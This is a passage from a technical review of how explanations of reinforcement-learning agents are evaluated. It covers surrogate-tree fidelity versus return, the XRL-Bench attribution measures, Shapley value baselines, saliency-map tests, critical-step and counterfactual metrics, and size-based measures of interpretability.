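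A much larger comparison supports this. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained roughly 40,000 surrogates, including trees, linear policies and small networks. Surrogates trained by behaviour cloning earned lower returns than those trained with DAgger on both classic control problems and simulated robots.

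Even DAgger gives a harmless error the same weight as a fatal one. Bastani and colleagues changed this in Q-DAgger and adapted it to trees as VIPER. VIPER collects states as DAgger does, but before training each tree, it resamples the records in proportion to the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a). The low lander with a weight of 180 then appears 90 times as often as an equally common state with a weight of 2.

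Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with a small task, to which I have added only concrete numbers. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 65 cells. An exit near the left end, which the agent reaches by stepping down at the correct cell, is worth 99 points, and the right end is worth 98.5. The best policy walks left and steps down. "Always left" copies it at every step but one, misses the exit and scores nothing. "Always right" differs from it at every step but the last and scores 98.5. Plain agreement with the best policy, measured on the states each policy visits, is 97% for "always left" and 3% for "always right".

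| Method | Who acts while the program collects states | Weight of each state | Worst-case extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The network | Equal | T²ε |
| DAgger | The network, then each new surrogate | Equal | uTε plus a constant |
| Q-DAgger | As in DAgger | Largest possible loss | Tε plus a nearly constant term |

The ε in the last row is a weighted error, so it already includes how much harm each mistake can do. Q-DAgger's bound therefore stays small only if the surrogate is accurate in critical states. The proof doesn't cover VIPER's trees because it requires a convex loss, one without the many separate low points that can trap a training method, and trees don't have one. The experimental evidence for the weights is still good. On the game Pong, the smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger.

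For training methods that produce no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. Weights computed from these logarithms measure how much more likely the network is to choose some actions than others, which may not match how many points depend on the choice.

VIPER's weights lead a small tree to use more of its leaves on critical states, with fewer left for other states. The tree may therefore fly well but explain poorly what the network does high above the pad. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead adds a fidelity term to the reward, with a coefficient that sets how much matching the network counts relative to return.

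### Agreement scores in practice

Recent papers show that agreement and return are only loosely connected. For ReShap, Qian and colleagues ran each trained network for 1,000 episodes per environment and recorded every state it visited. They fitted three kinds of surrogate to these records: decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

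Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, chose training states very differently. They extended SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao that scores how much each input contributes to an action and groups states by these scores. The extended version looks for one state on the border between each pair of groups and labels it with the network's action. This leaves 36 training states for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 for Road Runner, which has eighteen. They averaged agreement over 100 episodes.

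In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a 100-leaf tree to imitate a network that reroutes electricity in a simulated grid. They kept only stressed states, in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit.

| Surrogate | Source | States | Agreement | Return compared with the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, tree | Qian and colleagues | Visited by the network | 78.0% | 45.6% |
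| Lunar Lander, logistic regression | Qian and colleagues | Visited by the network | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, logistic regression | Qian and Zhao | 100 episodes | 82.9% | Noticeably lower |
| Road Runner, tree | Qian and Zhao | 100 episodes | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
| Power grid, tree | Dmitruka and Freivalds | Stressed states only | 78.3% | 123% |

The agreement scores shouldn't be ranked across the whole column, because the tasks and states differ. The two lander surrogates can be compared fairly because they imitate the same network. The tree agrees with the network more often than the logistic regression does, but earns less than a quarter as much reward. The tree's mismatches may happen at worse moments, or they may lead it into states the network never visits. We can't determine which from an agreement score measured only on the states the network visits.

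High agreement can also be trivial. One of the Ms. Pac-Man networks in the ReShap study chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly call this case uninformative. The power grid network is a milder example. It has 219 actions available, but two of them dominate its choices in stressed states, and one leaf of the tree handles 89.6% of samples. Agreement of 78.3% is impressive compared with picking among the 219 actions at random, but much less so compared with a rule that always picks the network's most common action. Authors could report that rule's score as a baseline.

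A surrogate's agreement with the original policy also depends on its inputs. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained decision trees to imitate networks that steer a team of drones. Trees that used the drones' 14 raw measurements reached 78.2% agreement. With features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9% on 20,000 states held out from training. Agreement on held-out states shows that a tree hasn't just memorised its examples. But if those states come from flights the network controlled, we still don't know how the tree would behave when it controls the drones.

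Even with 97.9% agreement, a tree would copy a drone's whole 200-step flight only about 1.4% of the time if mismatches were independent. But Farooq and Iqbal mainly wanted to know whether the drones would collide, so they compared the collision risk calculated from the trees with the risk in simulations of the original networks. For seven drones, the figures were 0.41% and 0.38%. This comparison is better evidence for their purpose than the agreement score because it checks the trees' collision risk against that of the original networks.

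### Why a good return doesn't prove fidelity

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network, but not for someone who wants to understand it, because a surrogate that earns twice the network's return describes a different, better policy.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves to imitate networks in ten environments. In Lunar Lander, where 200 points counts as a solution, the unpruned tree averaged 233 points and the network it imitated averaged only 149. An engineer who judged the network by the tree would therefore approve a lander that falls well short of the standard. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network may have been overfitted, meaning too closely adapted to its training experience,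 and that the simpler tree generalised better, but they did not test this explanation.

In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged simulated robot learns to run, the tree scored 5,023 and its teacher, by contrast, scored 8,898. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the gap. Whatever the cause, the lemma implies that the tree must choose worse actions than its teacher in some states, so the gap is good evidence against fidelity. It doesn't show how common these mistakes are, because a few serious ones could account for the whole gap.

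Equal returns are harder to interpret. In Swimmer, another simulated robot, the tree and its teacher both had a return of 355. The two may produce the same stroke or different strokes that are equally fast. Gains and losses can also cancel out, as they nearly did for the lander, with returns of 250 and 253. Ringer and Tokic don't report action agreement, which would have helped distinguish these cases.

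The power-grid study shows another way a successful surrogate can mislead. Its tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds then measured which inputs each policy relied on by scrambling inputs and observing the effect. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on how the grid was connected. An operator who read the tree would learn a good set of switching rules but get the wrong idea of what the network responds to.

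Dmitruka and Freivalds list several possible reasons for the tree's better results. One is that the network picks its actions partly at random, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. Running the network with its most probable action every time would show how much of the gain comes from removing this randomness. If most of it does, the tree may be closer to the network's preferred actions than the difference in return suggests.

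### When "fidelity" means coverage

The word has other meanings in this field. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for the drop in an agent's return after researchers disturb the inputs or states that an explanation marks as critical. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a set of demonstrations, using a score that involves no second policy.

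The REACT method searches for starting positions from which an agent's behaviour is revealing. It begins with random positions, runs the agent from each one and keeps those that lead to the most informative episodes. It then alters and recombines these to make new positions, over 40 rounds. It scores each episode by how many different places the agent visits, how far its path lies from the paths already in the set, and how confident the agent is in its actions. This scoring rule is the "surrogate" in the paper's title, since it stands in for human judgement of how informative an episode is.

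Altmann and colleagues then compute the fidelity of the finished set as

S = Σ (length of episode / total length) · |R̄ − return of episode|

where R̄ is the average size of the returns, ignoring minus signs. The score is high when the returns differ widely from this average. Suppose we show four lander episodes of equal length. If each has a return of 250, the score is 0. If two have a return of 250 and two of 50, the average is 150, every episode differs from it by 100, and the score is 100.

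This measures the variety of outcomes in the set. Variety is useful in a summary, since four perfect landings wouldn't show an engineer how the lander behaves in trouble. But if a lander earns 250 from every starting position, a completely accurate set of clips would score 0. A set can also have very mixed returns and still leave out important behaviour, such as what the agent does after one leg touches the ground. Altmann and colleagues also use other measures that are closer to what "coverage" suggests, including maps of how often the agent visits each place.

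The shared name "fidelity" has already caused some confusion. Both papers by Qian and co-workers cite Altmann and colleagues for the idea that fidelity is how well a surrogate policy "covers" the original, but then compute action agreement. A tree that matches the lander's network on 95% of states and a set of clips with a fidelity of 100 are scored on unrelated scales. The tree's score could be checked by running the network on each state, while the clips' score doesn't depend on access to the network.

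## Do importance scores and counterfactuals show what drove a choice?

Researchers can test a surrogate tree by counting how often it chooses the same action as the network. A ranking of inputs doesn't specify an action, so it needs a different test. Suppose an explainer (here, a method that scores each input's importance) ranks vertical speed as the main reason the lander fired its engine. The usual test is to alter the vertical speed input and check whether the network's output changes. But researchers can alter the input in several ways and measure several outputs, and these choices can affect which explainer scores best.

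### Five measures in one benchmark

Xiong, Hu and colleagues at the game company NetEase built *XRL-Bench* to standardize such tests. It has five measures. In the table, k is the number of inputs the test changes, and the explainer's ranking determines which ones.

| Measure | Change to the state | What it records | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Replace the k most important inputs with zero | How often the action stays the same | Lower |
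| AUM | Replace the k least important inputs with zero | How often the action stays the same | Higher |
| PGI | Add slight noise to the k most important inputs | How far the network's output moves | Higher |
| PGU | Add slight noise to the k least important inputs | How far the network's output moves | Lower |
| RIS | Change the state slightly | How much the explanation changes | Lower |

AIM and AUM stand for accuracy on important and unimportant features, respectively, "masked by reference padding". PGI and PGU stand for the prediction gap when noise disturbs important and unimportant features, respectively. Xiong and colleagues describe AUM as a degree of disparity but mark higher scores as better, which makes sense only if AUM measures agreement, as the table describes it.

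The prediction gap for important inputs is

PGI = E[ |f(s) − f(s′)| ]

where f is the network's output, s′ is the state s with a little random noise on the k top-ranked inputs, and E is the average over many such s′. PGU is the same formula with noise on the k bottom-ranked inputs. For all four of these measures, Xiong and colleagues repeat the test for every k and take the area under the resulting curve, so an explainer has to order all the inputs well and not just find the top one.

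RIS, or relative input stability, compares the change in the explanation with the change in the state:

RIS = max ‖(e(s) − e(s′)) / e(s)‖ / max(‖(s − s′) / s‖, ε)

Here e(s) is the list of importance scores for state s, the first "max" picks the worst case among nearby states s′, ‖…‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. If a 1% change in the state can change the scores by 5%, RIS is 5. An explainer that gave the same scores in every state would have a perfect RIS of 0 but explain nothing. A faithful explanation should change abruptly wherever the policy does, such as at the height where the lander starts to brake. The formula also divides by each input, including the lander's two leg inputs, which are 0 for most of the flight.

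Four of the six environments give the state as a list of numbers: Lunar Lander, CartPole (4 inputs, 2 actions), Flappy Bird (12 inputs, 2 actions) and NetEase's basketball game Dunk City Dynasty (520 inputs, 52 actions). The other two, the Atari games Breakout and Pong, give it as images. Xiong and colleagues trained one agent per environment and saved its state-action pairs, from 3,776 for Breakout to 219,392 for Lunar Lander.

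There are seven explainers, five of which also work on images. Perturbation Saliency is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. SARFA also disturbs inputs, but it gives less weight to those that change the values of other actions as well. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around a single state. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a neutral input to the real one. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's internal calculations to approximate Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains a large set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then computes Shapley values for the trees.

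### Hiding an input and nudging it pick different winners

These are the results for CartPole, with the best score in each column in bold.

| Explainer | AIM ↓ | AUM ↑ | PGI ↑ | PGU ↓ | RIS ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | **0.134** | **0.960** | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | **0.311** | **13.7** |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | **0.655** | 0.312 | 18.5 |
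| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 54.7 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

TabularLIME has the worst AIM but a near-best PGI. TabularSHAP has the best AIM by a wide margin but the second-worst PGI. The two masking measures largely agree, as do the two noise measures, so the disagreement is between measures that hide an input and measures that change it slightly.

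AIM and PGI also disagree in the other games. We used the published scores to calculate Spearman's correlation between their rankings of the seven explainers, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It is 0.21 for both CartPole and Flappy Bird, 0.38 for Lunar Lander and 0 for Dunk City Dynasty. These figures are rough because there are only seven explainers, but two good measures of the same property should agree far better.

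A small example shows how both measures could be right. Suppose a policy balances a pole by pushing right whenever 10 × angle + velocity is positive. If the angle is −0.01 and the velocity is 0.5, the sum is 0.4 and the policy pushes right. Replacing the velocity with zero makes the sum −0.1 and reverses the push, while replacing the angle with zero leaves the push unchanged. AIM therefore scores an explainer higher if it ranks velocity first. But a nudge of 0.02 to the angle moves the sum by 0.2, ten times as much as the same nudge to the velocity, so PGI scores an explainer higher if it ranks the angle first. The policy is more sensitive to the angle, but the velocity produced this particular push, so "most important" is ambiguous unless we specify which of these we mean.

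### Zeros, second chances and a home team

Zero is a valid measurement for most of these inputs, but AIM and AUM use it to mean "no information". For the lander, a vertical speed of zero means that the craft is hovering. In CartPole, setting all four inputs to zero describes a motionless cart in the centre of the track with its pole upright, which is an ideal state for the agent.

The Flappy Bird scores suggest that this matters. The agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so a rule that always did nothing would match about 91% of its actions. Yet when Xiong and colleagues set the supposedly unimportant inputs to zero, the network kept its original action only 47% to 57% of the time, whichever explainer they used. The zeros must have made it flap in many states where it normally does nothing, so AUM was partly measuring how the network reacts to strange inputs.

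Some explainers give an input a negative score if it counts against the chosen action, and it isn't obvious whether a strongly negative input is important. Xiong and colleagues ranked the inputs both by absolute value and by signed value, and kept the better result. This gave explainers with negative scores two chances to do well. SARFA and Perturbation Saliency had only one, because their scores are never negative and the two rankings are therefore identical. Fixing one ranking for each explainer in advance would have avoided this.

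Xiong and colleagues also tested their own method, TabularSHAP, which came first in seven of the eight masking comparisons on the list-of-numbers games but in only one of the eight noise comparisons. They blamed the weaker results on the noise measures, saying that perturbation "lacks a solid theoretical framework". That may be true, but they chose those measures themselves. The masking measures, AIM and AUM, may also favour TabularSHAP, because they count actions and its trees learn to predict actions, whereas several of its rivals explain the network's numerical outputs. TabularSHAP also explains the trees rather than the network, so any mismatch between the two is a further source of error.

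TabularSHAP does have practical advantages. It took 0.003 seconds per explanation in Dunk City Dynasty, compared with about 10 seconds for TabularLIME and GradientSHAP. NetEase's engineers also used it to find out why a computer-controlled fighter kept adding an extra attack before a special move. The scores pointed to an input that marked the move as unavailable, and the cause turned out to be a bug in the game's interface. This anecdote is encouraging, but nobody tested whether the engineers would have found the bug as quickly without the tool.

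The benchmark's tables include no random ranking, so we can't tell how much better than chance any explainer is. The code is public, and another team could add a random ranking or replace the zeros with other values without retraining the agents.

### What should replace a hidden input?

Shapley values make the problem of hidden inputs easier to see, because their definition leaves exactly this choice open. Suppose the lander's network fires the main engine with probability 0.95 when it receives both speed and tilt, 0.65 with speed alone, 0.35 with tilt alone and 0.25 with neither. If we reveal speed first, it adds 0.40. If we reveal it after tilt, it adds 0.60. Its Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, which is 0.50. The value for tilt is 0.20, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.25 to 0.95. With n inputs,

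φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

where v is the output when the network knows only the listed inputs. This is the only division of credit that satisfies four conditions, such as giving equal credit to inputs that always contribute equally and none to an input that never changes the output. An exact calculation needs v for every subset of inputs. That means 256 subsets for the lander and 2 to the power 520 for Dunk City Dynasty, so in practice researchers approximate. One approach mentioned in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is to train a model that predicts the Shapley values directly.

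The four conditions don't determine v, and a trained network has no defined output when part of the state is missing. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give an example in which the choice of v changes the credits. A self-driving car reads a road sign that gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles), and turns right. If we assume that the car would turn at random without the direction, the direction gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. If we assume that it could also recognise the junction from the distance, each gets 0.25. The car's behaviour with the full sign is the same in both cases.

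There are three common ways to fill the gap:

- A fixed placeholder, such as the zeros in *XRL-Bench*. Beechey and colleagues object that an agent which never saw the placeholder in training has no reason to treat it as "unknown".
- Values from other, randomly chosen states. This can combine a lander high in the air with legs that touch the ground. The network still produces an output, but Beechey and colleagues argue that one cannot interpret a change measured in a state that doesn't exist.
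- Values from visited states that match the inputs we kept. If we keep "falling fast" and hide the altitude, we average the policy's behaviour over the altitudes at which it actually falls fast.

Beechey and colleagues prefer the last option, which avoids impossible states. However, it can give credit to an input the network doesn't use if that input is correlated with one it does. If the lander always tilts when it drifts sideways, tilt will look important even if the network uses only sideways speed. Random replacement gives such an input zero credit because it shows which inputs the network's calculation uses, whereas matched values show which inputs carry information about the action. Random replacement may therefore be better for finding a faulty sensor connection, even though it creates some impossible states.

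### Behaviour, return and prediction

An input can change an agent's action without changing its expected return. In the road-sign example, both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes. The direction and distance each get a credit of 0.25 for the decision to turn right, but Beechey and colleagues give each a credit of 0 for the return. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return there is 9 with either piece of information and 4 with neither, so each gets a credit of 2.5.

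The network's predicted value is different again. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a small grid in which the best move is always north. Hiding the agent's position can't hurt its performance, since it would go north anyway. But Shapley values computed from the Q-value give the vertical coordinate a credit of −0.5 in the bottom row, because knowing that the agent is in that row lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8.

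The opposite happens in noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, the best possible result is a draw, which scores 0, so a perfect agent's predicted value is 0 in every position. Shapley values computed from that prediction are 0 for every square, including the two opposing marks that the agent must block. When Beechey and colleagues instead computed Shapley values from the return the agent would actually get with squares hidden from it, those two marks received nonzero values.

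Their method for return, SVERL-P, hides inputs in the state under examination, lets the agent act on what remains, and gives it full information in all other states. An input can reasonably receive negative credit. In a taxi simulation, knowing the passenger's destination before the pick-up lowered the return, because a taxi that knew the destination but not the passenger's location tended to drive towards the destination.

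Of the five measures, AIM and AUM test behaviour because they count actions. When applied to a network that outputs Q-values, PGI and PGU test predictions, so noise can increase PGI even if the action stays the same. None of the five tests the return. An explainer could therefore score well on all of them by marking inputs that steer the agent between equally good options. This is a serious gap for an engineer who wants to know what made the lander crash.

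The exact demonstrations all use worlds with few inputs or few states. The largest, a version of Minesweeper, has about 175,000 states. Larger tasks would require estimating which states the policy visits for each set of known inputs, which Beechey and colleagues call "not trivial".

### Saliency maps against random maps

Huber and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons, on agents for four Atari games. They first tested whether the maps reflect what the network has learned. If they do, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change them. The team randomised one layer after another, starting with the output layer, and compared the maps in 1,000 states per game. Most methods passed. However, maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues changed surprisingly little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer has the most direct effect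 on the action. Huber and colleagues traced this to the method's formula, which adds up changes in the outputs for all actions. Using only the output for the chosen action largely fixed the problem.

Their fidelity test works in the opposite direction from AIM. It starts with a completely hidden screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen), in the order of importance given by the map. If the map is right, the output for the original action should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues hid pixels either with black or with random colours. They measured either the Q-value or the *advantage*, which is how much better the chosen action is than the general value of the state. They also scored random maps, which *XRL-Bench* lacks. These are some of the results for Pac-Man:

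| Output and filling | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | **3.08** | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, random colours | 0.54 | 0.76 | **1.10** | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | **1.70** | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random colours | −0.52 | −0.74 | **−0.01** | −0.22 |

Occlusion, which covered square patches of the screen with black, did far better than a random map when the test also used black, but worse than one when the test used random colours. When Huber and colleagues made the patches grey, its Q-value score with random colours rose from 0.54 to 2.98, and its scores with black fell to about the level of random maps. A method therefore does well when the test alters the picture in the same way as the method does. The same bias could affect any comparison of this kind, including those in *XRL-Bench*, where TabularLIME's best results came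 from the noise measures that most resemble its own procedure.

The best method also depended on the output being explained, with SARFA doing best for the advantage and Occlusion for the Q-value. In the examples that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA's maps never marked the on-screen score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The score is a good clue to how well the game is going but needn't affect the next move, so both kinds of map may be accurate about different outputs.

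Scores also varied widely between states. Huber and colleagues had tuned the methods' settings on the same insertion test, trying 4,918 combinations, so the results show roughly how well each method can do when optimised for the test. Even so, no method did well on all four versions.

### From a bright patch to a claim about strategy

A saliency map can accurately show which pixels mattered to an agent even when people misinterpret what the map means. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. In 40 of them (87%), researchers proposed what the agent had learned, not just where it was "looking". Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence.

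Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories by changing the game itself rather than just the pixels. They used Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers move objects or reset the score, so every altered screen still shows a valid game state. For each story, they wrote down what should happen if it were true.

The best-known example comes from Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel at one side and send the ball through it, and saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways and also mirrored the whole scene, and the pattern did not follow the tunnel, so at least part of the highlighting depended on where the tunnel was.

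In Amidar, a maze game, the maps kept highlighting the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in every case, often because it died early, but the size of the drop varied widely. The score's brightness on the maps hardly changed, and correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. These tests confirmed that the score mattered to this agent, as the maps suggested, but the maps did not show how the agent used it.

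The last story, that enemies in Amidar light up on the saliency map when they come close because the agent has learned to avoid them, was mistaken. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness was between −0.30 and 0.12. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation was within 0.07 of zero.

They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. The evidence comes from two games and one type of agent, so it can't establish how often such stories are wrong. But insertion and masking scores measure the effect of changing pixels, so a good score would not have settled any of the three questions, each of which was about an object or a strategy.

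### Testing which steps mattered

Some explanations identify important time steps instead of important inputs, for example the eight steps that decided a landing. The natural test is to disrupt the agent's actions at those steps and measure how much the return falls. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes the reverse test, in which researchers disrupt the steps marked as unimportant and expect the return to change little.

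*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with Pong. Just after the agent has hit the ball, it can move its paddle at random for a while without affecting the game, but random moves when the ball is about to arrive will probably lose the point. The method trains a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones while keeping the return the same. The steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. The method doesn't need the agent's Q-values, which Cheng and colleagues consider an unreliable guide to which steps affect the final reward.

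Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, score such explanations with

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where l is the length of the window of steps that the explanation marks as most important, L is the length of the episode, d is the average change in return when the agent acts at random in that window, and d_max is the largest possible change. Suppose a landing takes 200 steps and an explanation marks 10 of them, or 5%. If random actions there cost 200 points out of a possible 400, the score is log(0.5) − log(0.05), or about 2.3. If they cost only 20 points, it is 0, because 5% of the episode accounts for 5% of the possible damage. The second term prevents an explanation from scoring well just by marking half the flight.

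This test measures the return directly, but it has three problems. It favours StateMask, which also learns by randomising actions, just as a test with black filling favours black patches. It can also miss steps that matter. If the lander could brake at either step 60 or step 90, spoiling one burn may not lower the return, because the other makes up for it. Finally, random actions are a crude alternative to the policy's own. On a straight mountain road, random steering is disastrous at every step, even though the driver has no interesting decision to make.

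*RICE* also includes a test that doesn't depend on this score. Cheng and colleagues restarted training partly from the critical states and compared the result with restarting from randomly chosen ones. The critical states clearly helped training in some tasks but were barely better than random ones in others. In a driving simulator, the agent's reward rose from 10.3 to 17.0 with critical states but only to 11.7 with random ones. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the reward was 3,664 with critical states and 3,649 with random ones, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs with random states.

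### Counterfactuals in a world that moves

Counterfactuals are easier to check, at least in one respect. If the explanation is that the lander would have done nothing had it been falling more slowly, we can give the network that state and see whether it does nothing. This test measures *validity*. The other usual measures are *proximity* (how little the state changes) and *sparsity* (how few inputs change), and all three come from work on classifiers. Gajcin and Dusparic point out in *RACCER* (2023) that methods for reinforcement learning had kept the same feature-based properties.

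Those properties don't account for time. Moving one pawn back a square changes a chess position very little, but pawns can't move backwards, so no sequence of moves leads there from the current position. *Reachability* is whether the agent could get from the real state to the counterfactual one. A simple way to score it is to count the actions needed, which also measures *temporal distance*. For the lander, being ten metres higher changes only one input but may take dozens of steps of thrust. The state two steps from now may differ slightly in six inputs, but it is much closer in time.

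*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* similarly extends validity to cover desired results that are plans or whole policies, as well as single actions. For example, a counterfactual might describe what would have made the lander head for a different landing site.

Chance adds another complication. *ACTER* (2024) looks for alternative sequences of actions that would have avoided a failure, such as giving a plant more water a few days before it died. There, validity means that the new sequence avoids the failure in that particular episode. A separate measure, stochastic uncertainty, covers the other ways in which chance events could have turned out. With N simulated replays we could estimate the corresponding *certainty* as

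certainty = (number of replays that avoid the failure) / N

Suppose an earlier burn would have saved the lander in the wind it actually met, but would have saved it in only 55 of 100 replays with other gusts. The counterfactual is valid, but its certainty is 0.55. An engineer who always burned earlier would still lose almost half the landers.

Reachability and certainty are good measures of whether a counterfactual is sound advice, but much weaker evidence of what drove the choice. "Had it braked twenty steps earlier, it would have landed" can be reachable, valid and almost certain without explaining why the network waited. To explain that, a counterfactual has to change the network's input and show that its action changes too. Even then, it shows only that this set of changes is enough to alter the action. If it changes both speed and tilt, someone still has to change each one separately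 to find out whether both were necessary.

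## Is a smaller policy easier to understand?

A faithful explanation still has to be readable. Researchers usually measure readability by size, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, and treat smaller policies as easier to understand. This lets them avoid recruiting volunteers to test readability, but each measure relies on an assumption about how people read.

| Measure | What it counts | Assumption behind it |
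|---|---|---|
| Nodes or leaves | Tests and actions in the whole tree | People read every branch, and all branches are equally hard |
| Depth | Tests on the longest path to an action | People follow one path at a time |
| Parameters | Numbers set by training, such as thresholds and weights | A weight is as easy to take in as a threshold |
| Bytes | Length of the policy as a program | Longer text is harder to read |
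| Inference time | Seconds a computer needs to choose one action | Steps that are slow for a computer are slow for a person |
| Verification time | Seconds software needs to prove a property | Policies that are hard to check are hard to understand |
| Reconstruction | How well a language model can explain a program and rebuild it from the explanation | Language models and people struggle with the same programs |

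In their 2025 comparison of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues criticise several uses of these measures. Some papers, including the one in which Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, compare trees by number of nodes, although someone working out a single action never looks at most of them. Bastani and colleagues also compared trees with neural networks by verification time, but the two need different software, which may account for part of the gap. Speed comparisons are similarly unfair if one policy uses a graphics chip and the other runs line by line.

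### A short list and a shallow tree

Two small policies for the lander rank differently by number of leaves than by depth. One is a balanced tree with seven tests and eight leaves, in which every action takes three tests. The other is a *decision list* with five tests and six leaves, in which each test either settles the action or sends the reader on to the next test. The list has fewer tests and leaves, but it is deeper, because a state that reaches its last test takes five comparisons.

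The list could also have a shorter average path. Suppose its first test decides the action in 80% of the visited states, and each of the other four tests decides it in 5%. Choosing an action then takes 1.5 comparisons on average, half as many as in the balanced tree. In a gusty wind, though, the lander might reach the later tests much more often.

Parameter counts can mislead when the policies have different forms. A linear policy for the lander computes a weighted sum plus a constant for each of the four actions, which takes 36 parameters. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 thresholds, so it looks almost twice as large. But choosing an action takes 32 multiplications with the linear policy and six comparisons with the tree, and most people would rather do the comparisons.

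### Forty thousand policies in plain Python

Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that work for policies of any form. They used inference time to represent the effort of working out one action, and size in bytes to represent the effort of reading the whole policy. These correspond to the two parts of simulatability that Lipton distinguished.

Their roughly 40,000 surrogates imitated neural networks that other researchers had already trained. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games, where the inputs were the positions of objects instead of pixels. The surrogates came from 15 classes: one linear class, five sizes of ordinary decision tree, five sizes of *oblique* tree (in which each test weighs several inputs together) and four sizes of small neural network.

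The crucial step is *unfolding*, in which Kohler and colleagues rewrote each policy as plain Python with every operation written out in sequence. Normally, a program that runs a policy gets the next action through a single call to a software library, so the arithmetic doesn't appear in the program itself. Their example is a linear policy for MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The unfolded program computes three sums, the first of which is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and then finds the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same class had nearly the same measured time and size, even when one had many more parameters than another.

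After unfolding, trees were faster than neural networks, but some networks took up less space than trees with a similar number of parameters.

For each environment, Kohler and colleagues then took the policy with the best return from each class and ran it for another 100 episodes on the same processor. Neural networks best balanced return and simplicity on LunarLander, and trees did on Pong, whichever measure of simplicity they used. LunarLander policies could become simpler up to a point without losing return, while only policies that were simple enough solved Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs compared with Pong's 20. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be, especially when they measured simplicity by inference time.

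This is good evidence against choosing a tree for every task on the grounds that trees are interpretable, but much weaker evidence that inference time and size in bytes measure how easily people understand a policy. Kohler and colleagues recruited no participants. They compared their results with earlier user studies, mostly of classifiers, which had found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The results for inference time matched those studies. The results for size sometimes favoured networks, and Kohler and colleagues counted this as support too, because Lipton had argued that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. But if results favouring either trees or networks count as support, the comparison can hardly show whether the proxies are valid.

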